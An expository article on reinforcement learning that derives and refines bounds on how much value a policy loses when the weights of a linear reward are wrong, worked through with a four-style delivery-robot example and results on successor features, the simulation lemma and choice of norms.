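# How much a policy loses when linear reward weights are wrong

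## Rewards as weighted features and the cost of wrong weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score, called the reward. Most video games have a built-in score, but driving does not. A driver wants to arrive soon, hit nothing and keep the passengers comfortable. To combine these goals into a single number, an engineer usually measures each one separately, multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. The weights determine how much speed, damage and comfort count relative to one another. If they are somewhat wrong, the agent may settle on behaviour that is worse, judged by the right weights, than the best behaviour available to it. How much worse depends on both the task and the size of the mistake.

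### Policies and their value

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor. For a car on a highway, the state might hold the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, an action might be steering or braking, and the probabilities, called the task's dynamics, describe how the traffic moves next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

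A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, possibly at random. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states and collects a reward at each step: r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The value of the policy is the average, over all the chance involved, of the discounted sum of these rewards:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, provided that the rewards are bounded. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The factor 1/(1−γ) also appears in the standard bound on the loss from wrong weights,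 because small errors in the reward at each step add up in the same way.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. There may be several optimal policies, all with the same value.

### The linear reward

Suppose that at each step someone can measure a list of k quantities, the feature vector φ. In the highway example of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one feature records whether the car has just collided with another and a second records whether it is in the middle lane. A linear reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products:

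r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

The features in a linear reward may be any function of the state, however complicated, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) notes. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) points out that one of the features could be the reward itself, so the linear form can express any reward. The restrictive assumption is that the designer already has the right features and is unsure only about the weights.

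Rewards that are weighted sums are also common outside robotics. Developers of language models often grade an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and clarity. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores.

Putting the linear reward into the definition of value gives the identity on which everything else rests. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the average:

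V(π) = E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + γ² w·φ₂ + …]

= w·E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, a term from Abbeel and Ng. Its i-th entry is the expected discounted total of the i-th feature. Barreto and colleagues derive the same identity for an agent that starts from a given state with a given action.

The identity is useful because it splits the value into feature expectations, which depend on the dynamics and the policy but not on the weights, and the weights themselves, which express only what is wanted. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose output of various goods is fairly stable while prices vary a great deal. New prices change w but not the quantities that each production plan yields. Multiplying a policy's feature expectations by new weights therefore gives its value under those weights, without the need to run the policy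 again.

Each policy can be drawn as a point in a space with k dimensions, and the best policy for the weights w is the point that lies farthest in the direction of w. The length of w doesn't affect which policy is best, because doubling all the weights doubles the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. Abbeel and Ng add that an agent can reach any point on the line between two policies by flipping a biased coin once, at the start, to decide which of the two to follow from then on.

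### Where the weights come from

Most often a person sets the weights by hand. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) is a typical case. Its reward penalizes collisions, departures from the desired speed, and needless lane changes and accelerations, with weights of 1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01 chosen by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked the researchers behind published driving agents how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written down a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or features until the trained agent drove to their satisfaction.

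Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with staying parked. Of the nine published rewards for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher total. Wrong weights may not be the only cause, since most of these rewards also rewarded the car for habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, which nobody wants for their own sake.

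Even experienced practitioners can struggle to choose good weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and asked them to match an expert's preferences. Six of them saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert's ranking of recorded landings. The other five did not, and changed their weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on the final weights of these five landed on the target pad in 20% of trials, against 63% for the six with the score. The groups are tiny, and results within the group of five varied widely. The standard error of their 20% average is also 20 percentage points, which is about the largest possible for five success rates with that average, so one person's weights must have worked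 nearly every time and the other four's almost never.

A second source of weights is demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng observe that people teach a young adult to drive by showing them, and that even competent drivers could not confidently write down their own weights. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. More than one reward will fit. Gammelli and colleagues note that weights of zero make every policy optimal and therefore "explain" any demonstration, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates. Designers also sometimes change the weights that the method returns. The planner in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), which steers small vehicles that travel in pairs, started from weights fitted to 900 recorded moments of human driving. The fit used single instants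 and missed faults that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides. Several of the planner's weights now differ from the fitted ones.

A third way to get weights is to ask a person which of two outcomes is better, as in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026). Each answer rules out the weight vectors that would have ranked the pair the other way, which shrinks the region of remaining candidates. A language model can also supply the weights. In *Focal Reward* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each question with its rubric and gives each criterion a weight, with the weights summing to one.

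All of these methods produce an estimate of the weights. The true weights, w*, express what is wanted, while the agent optimises the reward defined by the estimated weights, ŵ. The weight error is Δw = ŵ − w*.

### The loss

Let π* be the best policy under the true weights and π̂ the best policy under the estimated weights. The loss is the value that the agent gives up by following π̂, measured with the true weights:

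loss = w*·μ(π*) − w*·μ(π̂)

The loss is never negative, since no policy beats π* under w*. It is zero whenever π̂ is also optimal for the true weights, even if ŵ and w* differ. Brown and Niekum call this quantity policy loss and warn that it depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the true weights by ten multiplies the loss by ten without changing which policy is best, so a loss can be interpreted only once that scale is fixed.

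The definition covers only errors in the weights. It assumes that the features and dynamics are right and that the agent finds an optimal policy for ŵ. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this kind of error misweighting and gives the example of a traffic controller that should balance commuting time against acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions. If the designer gives acceleration too little weight, the reward still contains everything that matters, but in the wrong proportions. Rewarding high average speed instead of short commutes is a different mistake, because speed is the wrong feature. Measuring traffic only on the highways, which pushes congestion into side streets, is a third kind of mistake. Correcting the weights fixes neither of these, so results about Δw don't apply to them.

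### A robot with four driving styles

A small example shows how the loss behaves. A delivery robot picks one of four driving styles at the start and keeps it forever, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Each step has two features, speed and damage, and damage is recorded as a negative number so that both weights can be positive. The features at every step are (1, −1) for fast driving, (0.8, −0.4) for medium, (0.5, −0.1) for slow, and (0, 0) for standing idle. Because the features never change within a style, each style's feature expectations are its per-step features times 1/(1−0.9) = 10.

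The true weights are (1, 0.8). Medium driving has feature expectations (8, −4), so its value is 1 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = 4.8. The table gives the value of every style under the true weights and under two wrong estimates.

| Style | Feature expectations | Value at true weights (1, 0.8) | Value at estimate (1, 1.1) | Value at estimate (1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, −10) | 2 | −1 | 7 |
| Medium | (8, −4) | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
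| Slow | (5, −1) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Idle | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the true weights, the robot should drive at medium speed, which is worth 4.8. Suppose first that the designer gives damage too much weight and sets the weights to (1, 1.1). Slow driving then scores highest, at 3.9, so the robot drives slowly. Under the true weights slow driving is worth 4.2, so the loss is 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6. Because the speed weight is 1, one step at full speed without damage is worth 1, and the robot has lost a little over half the value of such a step.

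Suppose instead that the designer underestimates the importance of damage and sets the weights to (1, 0.3). Fast driving wins narrowly, by 7 to 6.8. Its true value is only 2, so the loss is 2.8, more than half of the best achievable value. The estimate also overstates the value of fast driving by 5, but such an error causes a loss only when it changes which style the robot chooses. The size of the loss then depends on how much the styles differ under the true weights.

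The damage weight was off by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second, so an error less than twice as large caused more than four times the loss. Calculating these losses required a list of every policy and the true weights, but a designer who had the true weights would use them. In practice, a designer can at best know that the estimate is within some distance of the true weights, and there are usually too many policies to list. How large can the loss be when only that distance is known?

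## The bound and its proof

The loss can never exceed a fixed multiple of that distance. Let ‖Δw‖ be the length of the weight error in the ordinary sense, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let B, the feature bound, be the largest length that the feature vector φ takes at any step. Then

loss ≤ 2‖Δw‖B/(1−γ)

A designer can calculate this standard bound without listing the policies or knowing the dynamics. The proof uses only the facts that the value of a policy is w·μ(π) and that π̂ is optimal for the estimated weights.

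### The proof, line by line

Write μ* for the feature expectations of π* and μ̂ for those of π̂. The loss is w*·(μ* − μ̂). Adding and subtracting ŵ·(μ* − μ̂) leaves it unchanged but splits it into two parts:

loss = ŵ·(μ* − μ̂) + (w* − ŵ)·(μ* − μ̂)

The first part compares the two policies under the estimated weights. It can't be positive, because no policy beats π̂ there, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. In the second part w* − ŵ equals −Δw, and moving the minus sign into the other bracket gives

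loss ≤ Δw·(μ̂ − μ*)

A weight error does harm only to the extent that it favours features the chosen policy collects more of than the best policy does. An error in the weight of a feature that both policies collect equally adds nothing to the loss. The same idea works without features. The proof in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) relates the loss to the reward error in each state and to the difference in the two policies' discounted visits to that state.

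Two more steps remove the policies from the formula. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

loss ≤ ‖Δw‖ ‖μ̂ − μ*‖

The last step is to bound the distance between μ̂ and μ*. No feature vector is longer than B, so the discounted sum of the feature vectors along a run has length at most B + γB + γ²B + … = B/(1−γ). The vector μ(π) is the average of these sums over runs, and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so ‖μ(π)‖ ≤ B/(1−γ) for every policy π. Therefore μ̂ and μ* are at most 2B/(1−γ) apart, which completes the proof.

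The delivery robot example shows how much each step of the proof loosens the bound. The robot's longest feature vector is (1, −1), for fast driving, so B = √2 ≈ 1.41. The factor 1/(1−γ) is 10. The weight error has length 0.3 for the first estimate and 0.5 for the second.

| | Estimate (1, 1.1) | Estimate (1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Δw·(μ̂ − μ*) | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| ‖Δw‖ ‖μ̂ − μ*‖ | 1.27 | 3.16 |
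| Standard bound | 8.49 | 14.1 |

Nearly all the slack comes from the last of the three steps, which allows the two policies to be 28.3 apart when the actual distances are 4.24 and 6.32. Both bounds are useless for this robot. Its best style is worth 4.8 and its worst is worth 0, so it could never lose more than 4.8 whatever weights the designer chose. But the bound has to cover every task with the same B and γ, including tasks where a wrong choice loses far more than it does here.

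### Where the factor of 2 comes from

A second proof looks at one policy at a time. Changing the weights from w* to ŵ changes the value of a policy π by Δw·μ(π), and this shift can't be larger than

η = ‖Δw‖B/(1−γ)

in either direction. Now compare the two policies. Under the estimated weights π* is worth at least its true value minus η, and π̂ is worth at most its true value plus η. Since π̂ comes out on top under the estimated weights,

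w*·μ* − η ≤ ŵ·μ* ≤ ŵ·μ̂ ≤ w*·μ̂ + η

Comparing the two ends of the chain gives a loss of at most 2η, which is the standard bound. The factor of 2 appears because the errors on two policies can add up. In the worst case, the estimate undervalues the best policy by η and overvalues the chosen one by η.

Giving damage too much weight lowers the value of the robot's medium driving by 1.2 and that of its slow driving by 0.3. Because both values fall, the shifts partly cancel, and slow driving gains only 0.9 on medium driving, although η would allow each value to shift by up to 4.24.

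This argument also works for rewards that aren't linear. Barreto and colleagues prove that if two rewards never differ by more than δ at any state and action, the policy that is optimal for one loses at most 2δ/(1−γ) under the other, from every starting state. With linear rewards, δ is the largest absolute value of Δw·φ, which is at most ‖Δw‖B, so the standard bound follows. The standard bound can be somewhat weaker than 2δ/(1−γ). For the first estimate, the robot's features keep |Δw·φ| to at most 0.3, so 2δ/(1−γ) is 6, while the standard bound is 8.49.

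Sometimes a designer can limit the value shift directly rather than through the error in the weights. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, had an expert score whole runs and fitted linear weights to the scores by regression. The scoring error is the gap between a run's score and its true value, and the fitting error is the gap between the score and the value the fitted weights give. If the feature expectations of both π* and π̂ are weighted averages of the scored runs' feature totals, the loss is at most twice the sum of the largest scoring error and the largest fitting error. Neither B nor 1/(1−γ) appears in this bound, because the errors are already in units of value. If the only scoring error comes from rounding to a fixed scale and the regression fits perfectly, each score is off by at most half a step of the scale,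 so the loss is at most one step.

Burchfiel and colleagues also tested coarse scores on a navigation task based on a satellite image, using simulated scores for 30 random runs. With only five possible scores, the resulting policies still averaged more than 0.8 of the best achievable value. The theorem may not cover this test, because a good route need not be an average of random runs.

### Imperfect optimisation and finite runs

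Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. Suppose the agent's policy falls short of the best value under ŵ by at most ε. The term that the first proof dropped can then be positive, but no larger than ε, so the bound becomes

loss ≤ 2‖Δw‖B/(1−γ) + ε

The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* prove a general form of this bound for an agent that plans with an estimated model. The loss is at most twice the largest value shift over all policies, plus the optimiser's shortfall ε. The two sources of error add, so one can study them separately. The ε term is a worst case, and poor optimisation sometimes helps. With the estimate (1, 0.3), medium driving scores 0.2 less than fast driving, so an optimiser that stopped 0.2 short could choose medium driving, which is the best choice under the true weights, and lose nothing.

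Many tasks end after a fixed number of steps H, and then there may be no discounting. Feature vectors of length at most B, added over H steps, have a total length of at most HB, so HB takes the place of B/(1−γ) throughout:

loss ≤ 2‖Δw‖BH

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, a policy may depend on how many steps are left, and the proof still holds. A ten-step run without discounting has the same bound as an endless run with γ = 0.9. If a run of H steps is discounted, the factor in the bound is 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1) = (1−γ^H)/(1−γ), which is smaller than both H and 1/(1−γ).

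### When the dynamics are wrong too

An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings can be wrong about what its actions lead to as well as about the reward. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits the effect of both errors on the value of a fixed policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let the model's rewards be off by at most ε_R in any state. Let its next-state probabilities be off by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute errors over all possible next states. Then the value of the policy in the model differs from its true value by at most

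ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

If only the weights are wrong, ε_T is zero and ε_R is at most ‖Δw‖B, so the lemma's bound reduces to the value shift η. The restriction on the size of the rewards doesn't matter here. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version for rewards up to a general maximum, and that maximum multiplies only the transition term, which is zero here.

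The reward term is linear because a wrong reward at one step affects the score of that step and nothing else. As long as the policy and the dynamics stay the same, the agent passes through the same states with the same probabilities, whatever the reward. *Approximate Planning* derives an exact identity from which this follows: with correct dynamics, the value shift equals the reward error in each state and action, multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits and added up. Doubling every reward error therefore doubles the shift. (The loss itself is not linear in the weight error, as the robot's two estimates showed.)

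A wrong transition puts the agent in the wrong state, and it may then collect the wrong rewards for the rest of the run. A single wrong transition can therefore lose almost the whole value of the run, up to 1/(1−γ), and one can happen at any step, which gives the second factor of 1/(1−γ). *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates reward and dynamics errors in the same way for agents that train inside a deterministic learned model. Its reward term is again the reward error divided by 1−γ. Its dynamics term also depends on how sharply the rewards, the dynamics and the policy respond to a small change of state.

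Lobel and Parr noticed that the transition term counts the same slips repeatedly. The usual proof adds a fresh error of ε_T at every step, as if the agent could keep going astray for ever, when an agent that has already left the right path can't leave it again. They instead track the overlap between the true and the modelled distribution over states. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t is left after t steps. Adding up the possible errors in reward gives

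|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

where V and V̂ are the policy's true value and its value in the model. Take γ = 0.99, correct rewards, and a model that sends 5% of the probability to the wrong states, so that ε_T = 0.1. The original lemma allows a value error of 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. The new bound is about 83.

A two-state task shows that no better bound is possible with the same information. Each state leads only to itself, and the first gives a reward of 1 per step while the second gives 0. In the model, the first state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R and transitions to the second with probability ε_T/2 at each step. The gap between the first state's true value and its value in the model then exactly equals the bound.

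When ε_T is zero, the new formula reduces to ε_R/(1−γ), the old reward term. It therefore doesn't help when only the reward weights are wrong, because the old bound on a single policy's value shift was already the best possible. When the dynamics are wrong, the new formula tightens the bound on the loss as well, since that bound is still twice the bound on the value shift.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's work as evidence that the usual simulation bounds are tight in their dependence on the horizon and the errors. That holds only in the limit of small errors, where the original lemma is the best linear approximation to the new bound. Lobel and Parr find that the original is very loose when errors are larger or γ is close to 1.

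### The cost of acting greedily on inaccurate values

Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the best value obtainable from each state, and then act greedily by taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) shows that if the estimate is off by at most α in every state, the greedy policy loses at most 2γα/(1−γ). At each step, the agent may overrate the action it takes by γα and underrate the best one by γα, so it can lose up to 2γα. If the agent instead estimates the value of each action in each state, the bound is 2α/(1−γ), as the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) show.

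Suppose someone uses this result to study wrong weights. The optimal value function for ŵ can differ from the true one by as much as ‖Δw‖B/(1−γ), so that is α. Singh and Yee also cover agents whose immediate rewards are off by ε_R, with a limit of (2γα + 2ε_R)/(1−γ). Putting in this α, and ‖Δw‖B for ε_R, gives

loss ≤ 2‖Δw‖B/(1−γ)²

For the robot's first estimate, this is 84.9, ten times the standard bound. With γ = 0.99 it would be a hundred times as large as the standard bound. Yet the policy is the same, because π̂ acts greedily on the optimal value function for ŵ, with the rewards that ŵ defines.

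The extra factor appears because the greedy argument relies only on the values being within α of the truth, and errors of that size could mislead the agent at every step. But these values are the ones π̂ earns under ŵ. The total π̂ earns over the whole run differs by at most η between ŵ and w*, and the second proof counts that difference once.

Another set of course notes, *Model approximation* (2024), makes a similar comparison for an agent that uses the true model to look one step ahead and the approximate values after that. This agent should do better than one that follows the approximate model throughout, but the greedy argument gives it a bound that is worse by a factor of about 1/(1−γ). According to the notes, this suggests that the greedy bound can be improved.

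Values that an agent has learned from data may have no such history, though. If a neural network's estimates of action values are off by up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 200 even when the weights are correct. In the bound for wrong weights, this loss is part of ε.

### Policies trained for several weight vectors

Barreto and colleagues derived the bound while studying transfer, which means reusing what an agent has learned on earlier tasks. Their agent meets a series of tasks with the same features and dynamics but different weights, and it keeps the policies π₁, …, πₙ that it trained for the weights w₁, …, wₙ. Given new weights w, it could use whichever stored policy scores best, but it can often do better by combining the stored policies.

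The method is called generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent considers every pair of stored policy and available action, and calculates the value of taking that action now and following that policy afterwards. Each value takes one dot product with w if the agent has kept the feature expectations for each starting state and action, which Barreto and colleagues call successor features. The agent then takes the action with the highest value across all the pairs.

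From every state, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. The agent could get the highest value among the stored policies by following the policy that has that value, and it later switches only to a stored policy whose value is at least as high. If one policy is best in one part of a building and a second is best elsewhere, the combined policy can do better than both. When the calculated values are off by up to α, the guarantee weakens by 2α/(1−γ), as it does for an ordinary greedy policy.

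Theorem 2 of their paper combines this with the bound for a single policy:

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × (B × distance from w to the nearest wⱼ + α)

The formula holds because the combined policy does at least as well as the policy for the nearest stored weights, apart from the α term, and the standard bound limits that policy's loss. With a single stored policy trained for ŵ, new weights w* and exact values, the formula reduces to the standard bound.

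There is one important difference from the situation of a designer with wrong weights. The agent in Theorem 2 knows the new weights when it acts, and the distance in the formula measures how unfamiliar the task is. If the agent has only an estimate ŵ of the new weights, both distances matter. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, prove a result for arbitrary rewards that covers this case. For linear rewards and exact values it gives

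loss ≤ (2B/(1−γ)) × (‖ŵ − w*‖ + distance from ŵ to the nearest wⱼ)

The bound adds the two distances and still has only one factor of 1/(1−γ). Their result also applies when the true reward isn't linear in the features, with the largest gap between the true reward and its linear approximation replacing B‖ŵ − w*‖. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the same method for approximately linear rewards when the agent has learned its successor features from data.

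Other extensions change the environment. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) allows the new task to have different dynamics, which adds two terms to the bound. One accounts for the distance between the dynamics, and the other arises because the stored features follow the new dynamics for only one step. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) covers games in which two opponents take turns. For a fixed pair of strategies, a change of at most δ in the reward still shifts the value by at most δ/(1−γ). The paper's version of policy improvement guarantees only the value of the worst stored pair of strategies, whereas the original one-player theorem guarantees the value of the best stored policy.

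Theorem 2 also gives a way to prepare for weights that are not yet known. Suppose the designer trains policies for enough weight vectors that every plausible w lies within a distance ρ of one of them. With exact values, the loss is then at most 2ρB/(1−γ) for any plausible w. Barreto and colleagues suggest saving memory by storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those of the policies already stored.

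Suppose the robot's speed weight is 1 and its damage weight can be anywhere between 0 and 1.5. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.6 requires a ρ of about 0.021, which takes 36 evenly spaced damage weights. The robot has only four driving styles, so at least 32 of the 36 training runs would be redundant. The number of balls also grows quickly with the number of unknown weights. Halving ρ doubles the number of balls when one weight is unknown, but multiplies it by about a thousand when ten are.

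In experiments, the method does much better than the bound suggests. Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect objects in a simulated building with four rooms, while the rewards for three classes of object changed at random from task to task. Across 250 tasks, the method's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. Two random weight vectors in this experiment are typically about 1.3 apart. With γ = 0.95 and features of length 1, the bound for a single stored policy is around 50, but no episode can return more than 13, because there are twelve objects and a goal, each worth at most 1.

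Their second experiment used a simulated arm that reaches for one of 12 targets. The features are the negative distances to the targets, and each task gives weight 1 to one target and 0 to the rest. The agent trained on four tasks and also improved on the other eight. But any two of these tasks are √2 apart by the theorem's measure, whether their targets are neighbours or at opposite ends of the workspace. How much a given weight distance matters depends on the features, and Barreto and colleagues leave open how to choose features so that nearby weights lead to similar policies.

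## How to measure the size of a weight error

The standard bound measures the weight error by its length, ‖Δw‖. This length depends on choices that don't affect what the agent does, such as the overall scale of the weights. If the designer of the delivery robot had set the weights to (10, 8), ten times the true ones, the robot would still drive at medium speed and lose nothing, but the weight error would have length 11.5 and the standard bound would be 326.

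### Scale and angle

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the distance between two rewards can overstate or understate how differently they rank policies. A reward R and a large positive multiple of it are far apart but rank all policies in the same order. For a tiny ε, εR and −εR are almost the same vector but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Suppose the robot's true weights were (0.01, 0.008) and the estimate were (−0.01, −0.008). The two are only 0.026 apart, but the robot would stand idle, which is its worst option. The standard bound still holds because the true values have shrunk too and the robot loses only 0.048, but that is all it could have gained. A small ‖Δw‖ is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the length of w*.

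The free choice of scale also leads to a better bound. Let D, the diameter, be the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The proof of the standard bound showed that the loss is at most ‖Δw‖ ‖μ̂ − μ*‖, and so at most ‖Δw‖D. Since π̂ is also optimal for cŵ, whatever the positive number c, the same argument gives

loss ≤ ‖cŵ − w*‖ D for every c > 0

The designer can pick the c that makes the right-hand side smallest. As c varies, cŵ moves along the ray from the origin through ŵ. If the angle θ between ŵ and w* is less than 90°, the point of the ray nearest to w* is the foot of the perpendicular from w*. The origin, the foot and w* form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is ‖w*‖, so the shortest distance is ‖w*‖ sin θ, and

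loss ≤ ‖w*‖ sin θ · D

At 90° the nearest point is the origin, and the formula still holds. Beyond 90° it stays at the origin, so the bound remains ‖w*‖D, which no policy's loss can exceed regardless of the weight error.

The robot's two most distant styles are fast driving and standing idle, so D is 14.1. The angle from the true weights is 9.1° for the first estimate and 22° for the second.

| | Estimate (1, 1.1) | Estimate (1, 0.3) |
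|---|---|---|
| Standard bound | 8.49 | 14.1 |
| Diameter bound, ‖Δw‖D | 4.24 | 7.07 |
| Angle bound, ‖w*‖ sin θ · D | 2.85 | 6.77 |
| Loss | 0.6 | 2.8 |

For the first estimate, the best rescaling shrinks the weights by 15%, to (0.85, 0.94). The best style is worth 4.8, so a loss of at most 2.85 guarantees the robot a value of at least 1.95. The diameter bound guarantees only 0.56, and the standard bound guarantees nothing. For the second estimate, even the angle bound exceeds 4.8.

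The closest published result to the angle bound is in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). It concerns which pairs of policies the true reward could rank in the opposite order from the estimated reward when the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. In terms of weights, if policy A scores higher than policy B under ŵ, some true weights within angle θ of ŵ score B higher exactly when the gap between the policies' scores under ŵ, divided by ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖, is less than ‖ŵ‖ sin θ.

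For the robot's first estimate, this threshold is 0.23. Per unit of distance, slow driving beats idling by 0.76 and beats fast driving by 0.48, so no true weights within 9.1° of the estimate could reverse either ranking. Slow driving beats medium driving by only 0.07, which is below the threshold. A designer who knew only the angle could conclude that, of the other three styles, only medium driving might be better.

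Karwowski and colleagues also bound the loss of an agent that stops training early. For rewards of length 1, their bound is D − d cos θ, where d is the distance the agent's policy has moved since training began. This bound is loose for a fully trained agent. When θ = 0, the angle bound is zero, but theirs is zero only if the policy has moved the whole diameter D.

### Other norms and other units

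The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is one of a family of inequalities, each of which pairs a way of measuring Δw with a way of measuring the features. Such a pair is called a pair of dual norms. Ordinary length, the ℓ2 norm, pairs with itself. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries, pairs with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value:

|Δw·x| ≤ ‖Δw‖₁ ‖x‖∞

The product of a norm of Δw and a norm of x bounds their dot product only for some pairs of norms. For example, if Δw and x are both (1, 1), their dot product is 2, but the product of their ℓ∞ norms is only 1.

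The proof of the standard bound works with any dual pair of norms, and the best pair depends on the pattern of the errors. Only one of the robot's weights is wrong, so its weight error is 0.3 in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The largest single feature is 1, while the longest feature vector has an ℓ2 length of 1.41. Measuring the weight error in ℓ1 and the features in ℓ∞, instead of both in ℓ2, therefore lowers the bound from 8.49 to 6.

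Suppose a robot has 100 features that record which of 100 rooms it is in, so that one feature is 1 and the rest are 0. If every weight is off by 0.1, the weight error is 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. The feature bound is 1 in every norm, so the designer should measure the weight error in ℓ∞ and the features in ℓ1, which gives a bound a hundred times smaller than the opposite choice.

The size of the weight error also depends on the units of the features. If the designer records damage in a unit ten times as large, the damage figures shrink to a tenth, and the weights become (1, 8) and (1, 11) to compensate. The reward at every step is unchanged, and so is the loss. But the weight error grows from 0.3 to 3, while B falls only from 1.41 to 1.005 because the speed feature is still 1, so the standard bound rises from 8.49 to 60.3. With a unit a tenth the size of the original, the bound would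 be 6.03.

The angle changes as well, from 9.1° to 1.9° with the larger unit and 1.7° with the smaller, so an angle has no meaning apart from the units either. The angle bound as a whole is much steadier in this example, staying between 2.7 and 3.0. To remove the dependence on units altogether, let Bᵢ be the largest absolute value of the i-th feature. Then

loss ≤ 2(|Δw₁|B₁ + … + |Δwₖ|Bₖ)/(1−γ)

Changing the units multiplies Bᵢ and divides Δwᵢ by the same number, so their product stays the same for every i. This bound is 6 for the robot's first estimate in any units.

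### Centring the features

B measures how far the feature vectors lie from zero, and the zero point of a feature can be as arbitrary as its unit. The same temperature is a much larger number in kelvins than in degrees Celsius. In a task that never ends, subtracting a fixed vector c from the features at every step lowers every policy's feature expectations by c/(1−γ). This leaves the differences between policies unchanged, and the proof uses only those differences. B can therefore be replaced by the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the feature vectors, wherever its centre lies.

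The smallest ball around the robot's four feature vectors is centred at (0.5, −0.5) and has a radius of 0.71, half of B. With this radius, the bound for the first estimate falls to 4.24. This equals the diameter bound because the two vectors at opposite ends of the ball belong to fast driving and idling, and the robot can do either indefinitely.

If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the designer can subtract ½ from each. No feature is then larger than ½ in absolute value, and with the weight error in ℓ1 and the features in ℓ∞ the factor of 2 disappears:

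loss ≤ ‖Δw‖₁/(1−γ)

The same result follows directly, since every policy's discounted total of such a feature lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so two totals differ by at most 1/(1−γ). Only the width of a feature's range matters, so the bound also holds for the robot's damage feature, which runs from −1 to 0. For the robot's first estimate, the bound is 3. Rescaling the estimate to minimise the ℓ1 error lowers the bound to 2.73, slightly less than the angle bound.

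Centring can fail when some runs end sooner than others. Suppose the robot's run ends when it makes a delivery, and its only feature equals 1 at every step. All the feature vectors are the same, so the ball has radius zero and the centred bound on the loss is zero, however wrong the weight is. That bound would be correct if the task never ended. Here, a true weight of −1 means the robot should deliver as soon as possible, but an estimate of +1 makes it put off the delivery indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, delivering after one step gives a return of −1 and never delivering gives −10, so the loss is 9.

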